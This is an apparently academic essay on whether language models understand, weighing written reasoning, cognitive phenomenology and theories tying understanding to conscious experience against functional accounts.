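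Self-reports are a flawed test of understanding, because people often give false accounts of why they did something. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right but said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position could have affected them. If understanding required accurate reports of what caused one's answers, people would often fail to meet that requirement.

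An examiner does not need such reports, however. A student who understands the widget puzzle can say why 5 minutes is *right*, for example because each machine has only one widget to make, even if she does not know what made the answer occur to her. She should also be able to see when that reason no longer applies and change her answer. Requiring her to do this in words may be too strict, since people who have lost their speech after a stroke may still understand a great deal.

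A language model, like a student, can usually give a reason for its answer. The model's reason is weaker evidence of understanding, because its training text contains many explanations and it could reproduce one that fits. An examiner can allow for this, as with answers, by asking for reasons in cases nobody has written about and checking whether the model's later answers agree with those reasons. If they do, the reason plays at least part of the role in the model's answers that it plays in a student's.

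### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is about widgets and minutes, not vectors, and it looks much like the steps a person might go through in her head. Perhaps it provides the personal level that the arithmetic seems to lack.

Whether an AI system understands depends on which system one means. One can add a further distinction to the kinds of system that Chen and colleagues list, between a single pass through the model's layers, which yields one token, and the whole run, in which each pass can draw on everything the model has written so far. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this text to a notepad. A person who needs a notepad to do algebra can still understand algebra, even though the notepad does not. If a model understands a long problem, the understanding may belong to the whole system that writes, rereads and revises,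 with each pass being only a part of its thinking.

The written steps do affect the answers. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra, it wrote out reasoning every time. Its share of right answers on the three kinds of puzzle rose from 5 to 28 per cent, and its share of tempting wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 per cent. But other wrong answers rose from 15 to 43 per cent, because the model often chose a bad method or made mistakes in carrying it out. Written reasoning is therefore not enough to show understanding. A student may also write down an equation because the teacher expects one, without understanding the problem.

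The researchers also told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation. GPT-3.5's score hardly changed, and GPT-4's fell from 95 to 88 per cent. Written reasoning can be at most one of the ways in which a system understands. If it were the only way, GPT-4 would have given these right answers without understanding. It may have done so on puzzles that follow a simple pattern. But people who solve the bat-and-ball problem in a few seconds don't write anything down either, and it would be strange to say that they understand it only once they put the solution into words.

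A rival explanation of why writing helps is that every extra token gives the model more computation. Jacob Pfau and colleagues reported in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that models could learn to solve certain artificial problems by producing a row of dots before the answer, although they failed if they had to answer immediately. The dots contain no information about the problem, so the useful computation must have happened outside the written text. The models needed special training to do this, and the result does not show that the content of ordinary written reasoning is equally irrelevant to the answer. But improvement alone can't show that a model is using the content of the text.

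A better test is to change the text. Suppose a model has written that each machine makes a widget in 5 minutes, and an experimenter replaces the 5 with an 8 before letting it continue. If the model then answers 8 minutes for 100 widgets and 16 for 200, it is using the sentence as a premise. If it still answers 5, the sentence probably had no effect on the answer, or the model noticed that it contradicted the question. The experimenter can tell which by changing the question to match. The test does not show that the text accurately describes the model's internal method, but people's reasons can guide their later thinking even when they describe their own minds poorly.

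Corrections are especially informative. Suppose a model writes that the answer is 100 minutes, then notes that each machine would have become twenty times slower, and changes the answer to 5. It has used that note, together with what it knows about machines, to reject its first answer. Stich's linguist can use one belief to reject another in this way, but she can't do this with the rules in her language system. If a model corrects itself reliably, and on problems unlike those in its training data, there is good reason to credit the correction to the system as a whole. The arithmetic that produces each word is still subpersonal, as nerve signals are when a person changes her mind.

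## Is there an experience of understanding?

Block's superblindsighter knows that there is an X on his left without having any visual experience of it. Some philosophers think nobody could *understand* something without any experience, because understanding is partly an experience. They can be right only if there is an experience of understanding, and philosophers disagree about whether there is.

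Cognitive phenomenology is the experience said to belong to thinking and understanding themselves, beyond images, inner speech and emotion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* illustrates it with an algebra example from the philosopher Elijah Chudnoff. You read that if a < 1, then 2 − 2a > 0, and wonder whether this is true. Then you see why it is. If a is less than 1, then 2a is less than 2, so 2 − 2a is positive. At that moment you may say the formula to yourself, picture the letter a, and feel pleased. Someone who believes in cognitive phenomenology thinks you also have a further experience, that of seeing that the statement has to be true.

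If there is an experience of understanding, it is not a feeling of confidence. People who wrongly answer "100 minutes" to the widget puzzle may feel quite sure of it, and someone can follow every step of a proof and still feel uneasy.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Hardly anyone denies the weak claim that thinking makes some difference to what our experience is like. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) that all experience is sensory, but he accepts that thoughts affect experience through the words, images and emotions that come with them. *The Nature of Cognitive Phenomenology* (Smithies, 2013) defines cognitive phenomenology so broadly that it covers any experience associated with thinking. Even Prinz believes in cognitive phenomenology by that definition, so disputes about whether it exists are sometimes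 only about what the term means.

The strong claim is that thinking has an experience of its own, distinct from sensory experiences such as mental images, inner speech and bodily feelings. Pitt (2011), in *Introspection, Phenomenality and the Availability of Intentional Content*, holds that this experience differs from seeing and hearing as much as they differ from each other. He also thinks that every thought has its own version of it, so thinking that snow is cold is a different experience from thinking that snow is white. One could accept the strong claim without going that far, for instance by holding that the feeling of "getting it" is the same whatever one has understood.

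### Jack and Jacques

The best-known argument for the strong claim comes from Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994). Strawson imagines Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the same news broadcast in French.

1. What it is like for Jacques to hear the broadcast differs from what it is like for Jack.
2. Differences in their sensory experience do not fully account for this.
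3. So the difference lies at least partly in experience that is not sensory.
4. The best explanation is that understanding has an experience of its own, which Jacques has and Jack lacks.

Few people dispute the first premise. Sceptics attack the second, because the two men hear the same sounds differently. As Smithies explains, people who know a language hear separate words where others hear a continuous stream, and they hear differences between sounds that others miss. "Raw" and "law" sound alike to Japanese speakers, for example. Jack and Jacques therefore have different auditory experiences, and nobody has shown that this difference leaves anything unexplained.

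In 2011, Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet raised a more general objection to the second premise, that understanding may *cause* a change in experience without being part of the experience. Sparrows look different to someone who has learned to tell the species apart, but perhaps only because she now looks at the markings that distinguish them. Jacques's knowledge of French could likewise change what he listens for, and therefore what he hears.

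### Sentences to try

Defenders of the strong claim answer with cases in which one person hears or reads the same words twice. One example, from Charles Siewert, is "I hope the food's not too hot for you," which can be read first as a remark about spice and then about temperature. The sounds and grammar stay the same, but many people find that something in their experience changes.

Prinz agrees that something changes but says the change is sensory. We may picture a chilli the first time and steam the second. He thinks understanding a sentence also affects how we hear its phrasing, which replies come to mind, and what we feel. If someone says "I'm very hot", you might be annoyed by their vanity or get up to turn on the air conditioning, depending on how you take it. Defenders reply that all this can happen but doesn't have to. In the discussion that followed Prinz's essay, William Lycan asked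 what entitles Prinz to say that there *must* be imagery in every such case, and called the claim ad hoc unless Prinz had an independent argument for it.

In *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, Pitt (2004) proposes an experiment with sentences that are hard to understand at first. One is "The boat sailed down the river sank." Most readers take "sailed" as the main verb and stumble over "sank". The sentence means that the boat someone sailed down the river sank. It makes sense when you reread it with this in mind, and Pitt says the difference between the two readings is the experience of thinking the thought the sentence expresses.

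But you have also learned to group the words differently, and the change might come from that alone. To rule this out, Pitt adds a sentence with obvious grammar and obscure words: "The rhodomontade of ululating funambulists is never idoneous." It means that the rant of howling tightrope walkers is never appropriate. Learning this changes the meaning you grasp but not how you group the words. However, the example is a poor reply to Prinz, because few people can read about howling tightrope walkers without picturing them.

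A more abstract example would be a better test of Prinz's view. He admits that very abstract thoughts are the hardest cases for him, such as a mathematical problem that calls up no images. He says he finds only words and emotions when he thinks about one. Chudnoff's algebra is such a case. You can say the formula to yourself in the same words before and after you see why it is true, so Prinz has to attribute the whole difference in experience to feelings such as puzzlement and satisfaction, or to the extra words that went through your mind as you worked it out.

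Pitt's experiment may also produce only a general "Aha!" feeling. We could learn little about understanding from it, because it would be the same for sentences about boats and about tightrope walkers, and it could also accompany a misreading. Pitt answers that some sentences, such as "The boy the man the girl saw chased fled", stay hard to grasp long after they have stopped being puzzling, so grasping them is not just relief from bewilderment. Siewert's sentence about the food provides a better answer. You understand it on both readings, so a feeling common to all understanding can't explain why the two readings feel different.

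### Knowing what one is thinking

Pitt's main argument does not use contrasts at all. It starts from how easily people know their own thoughts. If you are thinking that snow is cold, you can tell straight away that you are having a thought and not a pain, and that the thought is not that snow is white. Pitt argues as follows:

1. People can know immediately, without observing themselves or drawing an inference, which thought they are consciously thinking.
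2. They could not know this unless each kind of conscious thought had an experience of its own, unlike any other, that made it the thought it is.
3. So each kind of conscious thought has such an experience.

Carruthers rejects the first premise. He thinks we learn what we are thinking much as we learn what other people are thinking, by interpreting evidence. The evidence about ourselves includes inner speech and mental images, and we interpret it so quickly and unconsciously that the result seems immediate. He cites experiments in which people sincerely give false accounts of their own behaviour, as the shoppers did when they praised the quality of identical stockings. But the shoppers were wrong about *why* they chose a pair, whereas Pitt's premise is only that people know *what* they are thinking. Smithies adds that thoughts about his mother sometimes strike him when he is not picturing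 her face, saying her name to himself or feeling any particular emotion, which would leave very little evidence to interpret.

Prinz disputes the second premise. He thinks we know our thoughts by hearing the words in our heads. Pitt replies that the words are not enough, since a three-year-old could replay the sentence "muons and neutrinos are leptons" in her head without thinking about particles. To know your thought from the words, you must also know what they mean. Prinz answers that we only seem to be aware of the meaning. A familiar word calls up related words and images so easily that we mistake awareness of the word for awareness of what it stands for.

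Perhaps some mechanism in the brain also reliably gives people true beliefs about their thoughts without any experience. Pitt objects that having such a belief is not the same as identifying the thought. If a nearby dog merely caused you to believe that it was a dog, you would not *see* that it was one. He is right about seeing, but he still has to show that we know our thoughts the way we know what we see. People may simply find that they know what they are thinking, as the superblindsighter finds that he knows about the X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pitt's argument depends on a controversial theory of introspection, according to which people are directly acquainted with their own mental states.

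Pitt's conclusion also seems too strong. In the same discussion at the National Humanities Center, Rocco Gennaro asked whether wondering if a star is 800 light years away feels different from wondering if it is 850. Most people would probably say that only the words differ, yet they know which of the two they are wondering about. Pitt points out that people can distinguish an enormous number of visual scenes, so it is not absurd to suppose that they have an enormous number of different thought experiences. This shows that such differences are possible, but not that they exist.

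Michelle Montague, in The Brains Blog's *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* (2017), argues that we must either accept that there is cognitive phenomenology or say that no thought is ever conscious. If thoughts only set off images and inner speech, we experience the images and the speech but never the thoughts. Carruthers can reply that a thought may be access conscious, in Block's sense, without having an experience of its own. He believes that thoughts become access conscious only when they are attached to something sensory. Only people who already agree that a conscious thought must have an experience of its own are forced to make Montague's choice.

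### Thoughts that arrive without words

Siewert also describes thoughts that seem to come with nothing sensory. For example, you suddenly realise that you are late for an appointment or have left your keys at home, and you can put the thought into words only afterwards. Prinz says he doesn't recognise such moments. When he suddenly remembers an appointment, he finds himself swearing and naming the appointment in inner speech. He suspects that a cue creates the impression of an earlier, wordless thought. For instance, someone might mention that it is Tuesday, a word your memory links with an entry in your calendar, and you mistake the gap between the two for a thought.

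The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has collected reports from people with no stake in the philosophical debate. His volunteers carry a device that beeps at random, and they note what they were experiencing just before each beep. In 2008, Hurlburt and Sarah Akhter reported that many of them describe "unsymbolized thinking", a definite thought without words or images. These reports make it harder to dismiss Siewert's cases as a product of his theory. But they still rely on introspection, and Carruthers would say the volunteers are interpreting themselves without noticing.

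Michael Tye and Briggs Wright questioned in 2011 whether a thought could be part of the stream of experience at all. They argue that experiences unfold over time, as hearing a tune does, but thoughts don't. If you say to yourself that claret is delightful, you are not a third of the way through the thought after the word "claret". They conclude that we experience the sentence, along with any images, sensations and emotions, but not the thought itself. This objection threatens the fourth step of Strawson's argument as well as Siewert's cases, since both treat thinking or understanding as something we experience. Defenders can answer that a sudden realisation is what an experience without stages would be like. Tye and Wright need a reason to think that every experience has stages, and examples from hearing and vision don't provide one if thinking is a different kind of experience.

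### Why introspection has not settled the dispute

Prinz says that when he introspects, it seems obvious to him that his experience of thinking is entirely sensory. Strawson finds it just as obvious that his own includes something more. Psychologists had the same disagreement about a century earlier, when Oswald Külpe reported thoughts without images and Edward Titchener could not find any in himself. Prinz believes that their failure to resolve it helped bring down introspective psychology.

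The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody can change a person's understanding and keep everything else fixed. A new interpretation nearly always brings some new image, feeling or emphasis, so a sceptic can nearly always point to a sensory difference. Looking for the experience may also alter it. Strawson says that we often think too fast for inner speech, and that the words come when we go over the thought more slowly. If so, a sceptic who inspects a thought may find words that the inspection produced. A defender may seem to remember a wordless thought that never occurred.

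Another possibility, raised by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, is that some people have cognitive phenomenology and others do not, which would explain why competent philosophers give conflicting reports. Most philosophers dismiss this idea, partly because there is no comparable dispute about whether people experience colours or pains.

It's also unclear where sensory experience ends. Nes, in *On What We Experience When We Hear People Speak*, defends the view that we perceive the meaning of fluent speech, much as we see that something is a cup or a tree. On this view, Jacques's grasp of what the newsreader means is part of his perceptual experience. Smithies points out that recognising even the individual sounds of a language takes a great deal of processing, yet everyone counts that as perception. Two people could therefore agree on everything Jacques experiences and disagree about whether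 to call all of it sensory.

Both sides have looked for arguments that depend less on introspection. Strawson argues that life would be boring if all experience were sensory. If three thoughts on quite different subjects fascinated you equally, but you did not experience what they were about, you would get the same feeling of interest from each, with only meaningless differences in the sound of the words. Prinz replies that a thought can interest us unconsciously, and that different thoughts lead to different sequences of images and words. Strawson's argument works only if people must experience what interests them, and they are often absorbed by a story or a painting without being able to say what interests them about it.

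Prinz observes that he can imagine a deep blue filling his whole visual field, with nothing else in his experience, but cannot think that the economy is in decline without words or images. This is some evidence against an experience of thinking that could occur alone, but not against one that always occurs alongside sensory experience. Pitch and loudness, for example, are different even though nobody can hear a note's pitch without also hearing it at some loudness.

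Prinz also appeals to simplicity. Everyone agrees that there are sensory experiences, and if they can explain every case, we have no reason to add another kind. Simplicity would be a good reason to prefer his view if both views explained the cases equally well, but defenders of the additional kind think the sensory explanations of the ambiguous sentences fail. A commenter who shares Prinz's conclusion was also unconvinced by this argument, noting that it would be simpler if all respiratory infections had one cause, but some come from viruses and others from bacteria.

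### Experience without a body

Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, draws a conclusion about machines from a version of the strong claim:

1. There is an experience of thinking that is not sensory and does not depend on sensory experience.
2. If so, consciousness does not require sensory processing.
3. If consciousness does not require sensory processing, then a conscious AI system, if one is possible at all, does not need a body.
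4. So a conscious AI system, if one is possible at all, does not need a body.

Turner accepts that most contrast arguments do not support the first premise. Jacques hears the broadcast while he understands it, so his experience of understanding may only be possible alongside a sound. A thought experiment by Uriah Kriegel comes closer to supporting the premise. He imagines Zoe, a mathematician who has no sensory experience, but for whom there is still something it is like to gain a mathematical insight. A sceptic will say there could be nothing it is like to be Zoe. Turner relies instead on reports of deep meditation and on a theory that explains consciousness by thoughts about one's own mental states, but does not commit to either.

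The second premise is also open to doubt, as Turner acknowledges. Perhaps a creature needs working senses to become conscious, and only later becomes able to have thoughts without sensory experience. Turner finds this suggestion coherent, but thinks its proponents need to explain how it could be true. If the argument's first two premises are true, it removes one reason for thinking that a system without a body could not be conscious, namely that all consciousness depends on the senses. It does not give a reason to believe that any AI system is conscious.

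### An accompaniment or a requirement?

Even if understanding has an experience of its own, it may not require that experience. Strawson compares Jacques, who understands French and has the experience, with Jack, who neither understands French nor has the experience. To find out whether the experience is necessary, we would need to consider a third listener, who can translate the broadcast, answer questions about it and spot the newsreader's mistakes, but who has the same experience as Jack when she hears it. Some people will say that she understands French without the usual experience, and others that she doesn't really understand it. Comparing Jack with Jacques doesn't support either answer.

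Pitt holds that the experience of having a conscious thought makes it the thought it is. This does not cover all understanding, because people understand a great deal that they are not consciously thinking about. Jacques still understands French in a dreamless sleep, when he has no experience of any kind.

If the strong claim is false, people have no special, non-sensory experience of understanding, so lacking it would not distinguish a language model from a person. Someone who thinks that models don't understand because they lack experience would then have to mean ordinary experience, such as seeing, hearing and feeling, and explain why understanding algebra should depend on it.

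## Does understanding require conscious experience?

People can know something without fully taking it in. Most people know that life is short, for example, but the thought seldom changes how they spend their time. The philosopher David Bourget argues in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* that experience is missing in such cases. He holds that to grasp a content is, roughly, to experience it, and that understanding something requires grasping relevant propositions about it. If he is right, a system that cannot have experiences understands nothing, however well it performs.

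### Four people who finally get it

Bourget starts from cases in which someone knows a fact and only later grasps it. He takes the first from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and cannot experience colours, even in her imagination. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red, but she grasps this only when she leaves the room and sees something red.

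Tara, who is good at mathematics, reads that the sun's volume is 1.3 million times the earth's, and she can easily reason about the figure. Then she finds a scale drawing. The cube root of 1.3 million is about 109, so if the sun in the drawing is 109 millimetres across, the earth is a one-millimetre dot. She appreciates how big the sun is only after seeing the drawing.

Annie loves animals and knows in detail what happens in slaughterhouses, but she eats meat. She then visits a slaughterhouse and becomes a vegetarian, although she learns no new general facts there.

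Sue is a philosophy student learning about supervenience. Facts of one kind supervene on facts of another kind if no two possible worlds differ in the first without differing in the second. Her instructor asks whether, if there is a god that exists necessarily, its existence supervenes on the number of stars. Sue can state the definition but can't work out the answer. Years later, with a doctorate, she sees that the answer is yes. A necessary god exists in every possible world, so no two worlds differ in whether it exists, however many stars they contain.

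Bourget calls a thought "empty" if the thinker does not grasp its content, and "graspy" if she does. He uses "grasp" to name whatever natural feature unites the four cases, much as people used "water" to name a certain substance before anyone knew its chemistry, and does not try to define the ordinary word.

### Why Bourget rejects inference

The feature might be skill at drawing inferences, as inferentialism holds. This fits Sue, who can now derive the answer, and Annie, who starts to act on what she knows. Bourget thinks it fails for the other two. Tara could already reason well about the sun's volume, and her reasoning improves far less than her grasp does. Mary might even reason worse about colours for a while, because the sight of them distracts her. Bourget adds that suddenly grasping an idea feels like something, while acquiring an inferential ability does not.

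He also considers a proposal, based on the work of Gottlob Frege, that grasping something means thinking of it directly. In her room, Mary may think of red only as "the colour people call red", and after leaving she can think of it without that description. But the proposal explains only Mary's case. Sue knew the definition of supervenience from the start, and the drawing doesn't give Tara a more direct way to think of the number 1.3 million.

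These objections work against accounts that consider only inference, but are less effective against those that include other abilities. The philosopher David Lewis argued that what Mary gains is the ability to recognise, imagine and remember red. She can now pick the red card out of two unlabelled ones, which she could not have done by reasoning. Tara can see at a glance that about 109 earths would fit across the sun, which she would previously have had to calculate. Grasping something suddenly comes with a feeling, but so does finding one's balance on a bicycle, and nobody concludes from this that cycling consists in an experience.

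### Grasping by degrees

In its simplest form, Bourget's theory is that someone grasps a proposition when it is the content of her experience. To grasp that something is red is to have an experience of something red, in perception or imagination. The experience he has in mind is not the "Aha!" feeling.

The simple form is too strict, because nobody can experience everything that Tara's sentence is about. Bourget thinks that experience can present people, danger and causes as well as shapes and colours, but not iPhones, electrons or galaxies. He suggests that it can present roughly the things our prehistoric ancestors often needed to think about. He therefore lets grasping come in degrees. A thought is graspy to the extent that it is made up of experiences, or dispositions to have experiences, of all the parts of its content or of close versions of them. Tara never experiences the sun itself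 or the exact ratio, but she experiences one sphere as vastly bigger than another and uses that experience to think that the sun is *this* much bigger. Annie feels something like the animals' misery. Sue experiences the logical structure of the sentences she says to herself, though not any god or stars.

Sue's case fits the theory least well, because the same processing of sentences might happen unconsciously. Bourget accepts that we can imagine this, but replies that in people the processing is conscious, and that we should not assume consciousness contributes nothing to it. This is a reasonable account of Sue, but it gives no reason to think that a system that handled the same logical structure differently would fail to understand it.

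Advanced mathematics raises a further difficulty, because nobody can experience a space with a hundred dimensions. Mathematicians picture two or three dimensions and use formulas for the rest, so Bourget concludes that even they grasp most abstract mathematics only partially. By his measure, a toddler's grasp of the fact that some things are red is more complete than any geometer's grasp of hundred-dimensional geometry. He softens this by separating completeness from quality. A grasp is good for a purpose, on his view, if it is complete enough for that purpose. But in mathematics, we can apparently find out whether a grasp is complete enough only by seeing what the person can do with it.

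Bourget also answers people who find it natural to say that the best language models understand their questions. He compares them to people who know no marine biology and find it natural to call whales fish. Models and people may give similar answers through very different inner processes, and he uses "grasping" to refer to the human process. The models' success also doesn't show that people reason without consciousness, just as the fact that models work without calcium ions doesn't show that our neurons can.

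The comparison protects Bourget's theory of human thought, but it also limits what the theory implies about machines. Whales swim even though they are not fish, and a model might likewise explain, predict and correct itself as well as an expert does even though it lacks the process Bourget calls grasping. His theory would then imply that the model does these things differently from us, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call this a second kind of understanding.

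### Can a thought be about anything without experience?

Bourget's theory is closely related to the phenomenal intentionality theory, according to which mental states have intentionality, or are about things, because of what it is like to have experiences. The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson hold that there is a pervasive kind of intentionality "constitutively determined by phenomenology alone". When you see a red pen on a table, for example, your experience presents the red as belonging to an object at a certain place in a room. It seems nobody could have exactly that experience without it presenting such a scene.

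The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three strengths of the claim that experience is the source of intentionality. They have very different consequences for a system that never has experiences:

| Strength | Claim | A system that never has experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some intentional states consist in experience | may still have thoughts about things |
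| Moderate | Every intentional state consists in experience or depends at least partly on states that do | can have thoughts about things only if someone else's experience can supply the link |
| Strong | Every intentional state consists in experience | has no thoughts about anything |

Many philosophers accept the weak claim, but it gives no reason to deny that a model without experience understands. Few accept the strong claim, because people seem to have too few experiences to account for everything they believe. For example, people believe that grass is green even when they are thinking about something else.

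Most defenders of the theory therefore choose the moderate claim. Its implications for machines depend on how they connect unconscious states with experience. Searle treated an unconscious state as a disposition to produce a conscious one. Others think an unconscious state is about something only if it has the right functional relations to the person's conscious states. On either account, a model that never has experiences has no thoughts about anything. Uriah Kriegel, however, holds that an unconscious state is about whatever an ideal rational interpreter would take it to be about. The relevant experience belongs to this interpreter, who need not exist. On his account, a model without experience might have states about widgets, if an ideal interpreter would take them to be about widgets.

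Even the stronger claims cannot show by themselves that a given model understands nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they are generalisations about all the intentional states that actually exist. They are based on reflection about human minds. A model with thoughts but no experiences would be a counterexample, so anyone who cites these generalisations against a particular model is assuming that the model is not a counterexample.

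The theory is also compatible with the view that experience is nothing more than a certain functional organisation. If that view is right, a machine with that organisation would have both the experience and the thoughts.

### The sleeping expert

A sleeping cardiologist still understands heart disease, just as Jacques still understands French in a dreamless sleep. Bourget's theory allows for this because it includes dispositions. If someone woke her and asked about a faulty valve, she would picture it, or have other experiences that made up her thought about it. But the ability to have such experiences is not enough on his theory. A "cross-wired" person might be able to picture a heart valve but only ever do so when trying to think about kidneys. This person does not grasp anything about hearts, because the picture plays no part in the thoughts that are supposed to be about them.

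Some defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory, including Galen Strawson, Angela Mendelovici and David Pitt, deny that stored beliefs have any intentionality that does not itself consist in experience. They can say that the sleeping cardiologist is ready to think about hearts, but not that her stored beliefs are about hearts simply because of what she would experience if she woke up. This is a serious drawback, since the difference between her and a sleeping accountant seems to lie in what each already understands.

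Bourget's answer is better, but it relies on the organisation of the sleeping cardiologist's brain, which is not an experience. That organisation explains both what she would experience if she woke up and what she would say and do. Bourget thinks it is understanding because it explains the experience, while someone who identifies understanding with ability would say it is understanding because it explains what she would say and do. An ordinary sleeper can't show which view is right, because she has both dispositions. To separate them, we would have to imagine a doctor who could diagnose and explain as well as ever but without any conscious experience of doing so, and Bourget distrusts intuitions about such far-fetched cases.

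Waking people may also understand things unconsciously. They often put a problem aside and later find that the answer has become clear. In *Are Phenomenal Theories of Thought Chauvinistic?*, Lennon discusses an experiment in which Madelijn Strick, Ap Dijksterhuis and Rick van Baaren asked people to choose among possible roommates. One group thought about the choice for a few minutes, while another worked on anagrams for that time. The anagram group tended to choose better, which the researchers attributed to unconscious thought.

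Lennon defends the view that every thought has an experience which at least partly determines what it is about. He replies that the states at work during the anagrams are unconscious states rather than thoughts. Like stored beliefs, they get their content from the conscious judgements they dispose people to make. He may not need this reply for the roommate experiment, since Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested 399 people in 2015. He still needs it for ordinary cases, such as realising that you must collect your son early because it is Wednesday, when you never consciously put the two facts together. If Lennon is right, unconscious states can have content and change as reasoning would change them. Experience is needed only to give them their content, and much of what we call working something out can happen without it.

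### Is the requirement unfair to unfamiliar minds?

Lennon calls a theory of mind chauvinistic if it denies mental states to beings that have them. For instance, a theory that identifies pain with a state of human nerve cells implies that a Martian without nerve cells feels no pain, even if it hurts as we do. A theory that requires conscious experience doesn't exclude the Martian, because it places no limits on what a thinker is made of. It would count a conscious computer as readily as a conscious animal. The complaint against this theory is that it excludes anything that thinks without the required experience.

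Lennon first considers objections based on human thought. The philosopher Robert Wilson reported thinking that George Bush was president while picturing a televised speech, then having the same thought again with no experience that he could find. Lennon answers that Wilson could have had an experience without noticing it, as people often overlook the feeling of their feet in their shoes. Lennon also allows that two people's thoughts about Bush may feel quite different, as long as they have something in common, just as crimson and scarlet are both red. Wilson's reports therefore do not refute the view, but Lennon's replies give no reason to believe it.

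Creatures without any experience pose a harder problem. Your zombie twin, which behaves just as you do but experiences nothing, takes an umbrella when it rains and can explain why. It seems chauvinistic to deny that the twin thinks it is raining. Lennon responds that the twin also winces and cries out when it is burned, yet feels no pain. In his view, the twin likewise acts as if it thinks it is raining but has no such thought.

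Lennon supports this with another imaginary creature, the "invert". It says that it is raining and takes an umbrella, but has the experience that you have when you think it is *not* raining. He finds the invert plainly irrational, because it acts against what it thinks. Someone who defines thoughts by their effects has to say that the invert believes it is raining and is behaving sensibly.

But the invert is irrational only if its experience determines what it thinks, which Lennon's opponents deny. They hold that the invert thinks it is raining, takes an umbrella for that reason, and has an unusual feeling as it does so. The comparison with pain has the same weakness. A state that does not hurt is not pain, because hurting is what pain is, but whether experience is essential to thinking in the same way is the question in dispute. Lennon shows that someone who believes understanding requires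 experience can exclude zombies without contradiction, but not that it is correct to exclude them.

### Feeling that one understands

When people judge whether they have grasped something, they usually go by how it seems to them. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed how unreliable this can be. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
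2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People gave themselves lower ratings after trying to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms much more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the illusion was not just general overconfidence. According to *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), it was much smaller for facts and stories, and absent for procedures. Other researchers have since found it in children and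 in experts. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in all.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. That person is asking for instructions, not an account of radio waves. Someone who can give the instructions may believe that she can also explain how the connection works.

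The illusion weakens Bourget's evidence but does not refute him, since he distinguishes grasping a content from feeling that one has grasped it. His cases depend on the characters' sense that they finally understand, and on the reader's memory of similar moments. Rozenblit and Keil also found that people overestimated their understanding most for devices with a high proportion of visible parts. Being able to picture something can therefore make people feel that they understand it when they don't. Tara may have gained something from her drawing, but her feeling that she has is weak evidence of it.

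The participants discovered how little they understood the devices when they tried to explain them and failed. This is good evidence that, at least for mechanisms, performance is a better guide to understanding than the feeling of understanding. A language model's claim to understand a subject therefore needs checking, just as a person's would.

### Understanding as a grip on structure

Many philosophers conclude that understanding consists in the abilities that behavioural tests check, such as explaining, predicting and coping with new cases. This view fits one purpose for which people use the word. Wilkenfeld and colleagues argue that people require a deeper explanation to say that someone understands why something happens than to say that the person knows why. They suggest that people do this to keep track of whom to consult, since someone with a deeper explanation can answer a wider range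 of questions. For that purpose, it makes no difference whether the expert has conscious experiences while answering.

In a recent paper, *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that a system can understand without conscious experience. They distinguish structural meaning, the relations among concepts that make coherent inference possible, from phenomenal access, the conscious experience of that meaning. In their view, a system understands if it responds appropriately to structural meaning, and experience affects only how a subject takes the meaning in. They conclude that language models have a real but unconscious form of understanding.

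They also argue that word frequencies in texts by people and by language models follow the same statistical law as certain quantum particles. They acknowledge that a program that only pasted old texts together could produce the same pattern, and that their main argument does not depend on the quantum theory. The distinction between structure and access can therefore be judged without that theory.

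One of their examples is the mathematical idea of a group, a set with an operation that obeys a few simple rules. After Évariste Galois introduced the idea in the nineteenth century, it turned out to have consequences that nobody had thought of. So there can be meaning that nobody is conscious of, but it doesn't follow that anything can *understand* groups without being conscious. A printed multiplication table for a group contains all of the group's structure, but the paper doesn't understand groups.

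The argument must therefore rest on the second part of their view, that the system responds to the structure. They point out that a model can translate an unpublished poem into another language in the style of another poet, which it could not do by retrieving an old translation or by following a fixed rulebook like Searle's. This is evidence of the abilities that make up functional understanding, but it leaves open whether those abilities are enough for understanding. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi say that once we think of meaning as structure, there is no independent standard by which the model's competence would be a mere simulation. But someone who holds that understanding requires experience will not agree to think of it in that way.

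They compare understanding to dancing. A person can dance well while barely aware of her movements, and a robot can dance with no awareness at all. They say we should therefore distinguish understanding from conscious understanding, just as we need to distinguish dancing from conscious dancing. Lennon compared understanding to pain, which nothing can have without feeling it. Much of the dispute depends on whether understanding is more like dancing or more like pain.

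Whether understanding requires conscious experience may depend on what is being understood. If someone can explain the widget puzzle and adjust her answer when the question changes, it is hard to name anything *about the puzzle* that she has missed, even if we learn that she had no conscious experience while doing this. Fully understanding grief, however, seems to require some experience, because grief is partly a feeling. Many people would say that a counsellor who says all the right things about grief but has never felt anything like it has missed something about grief itself.

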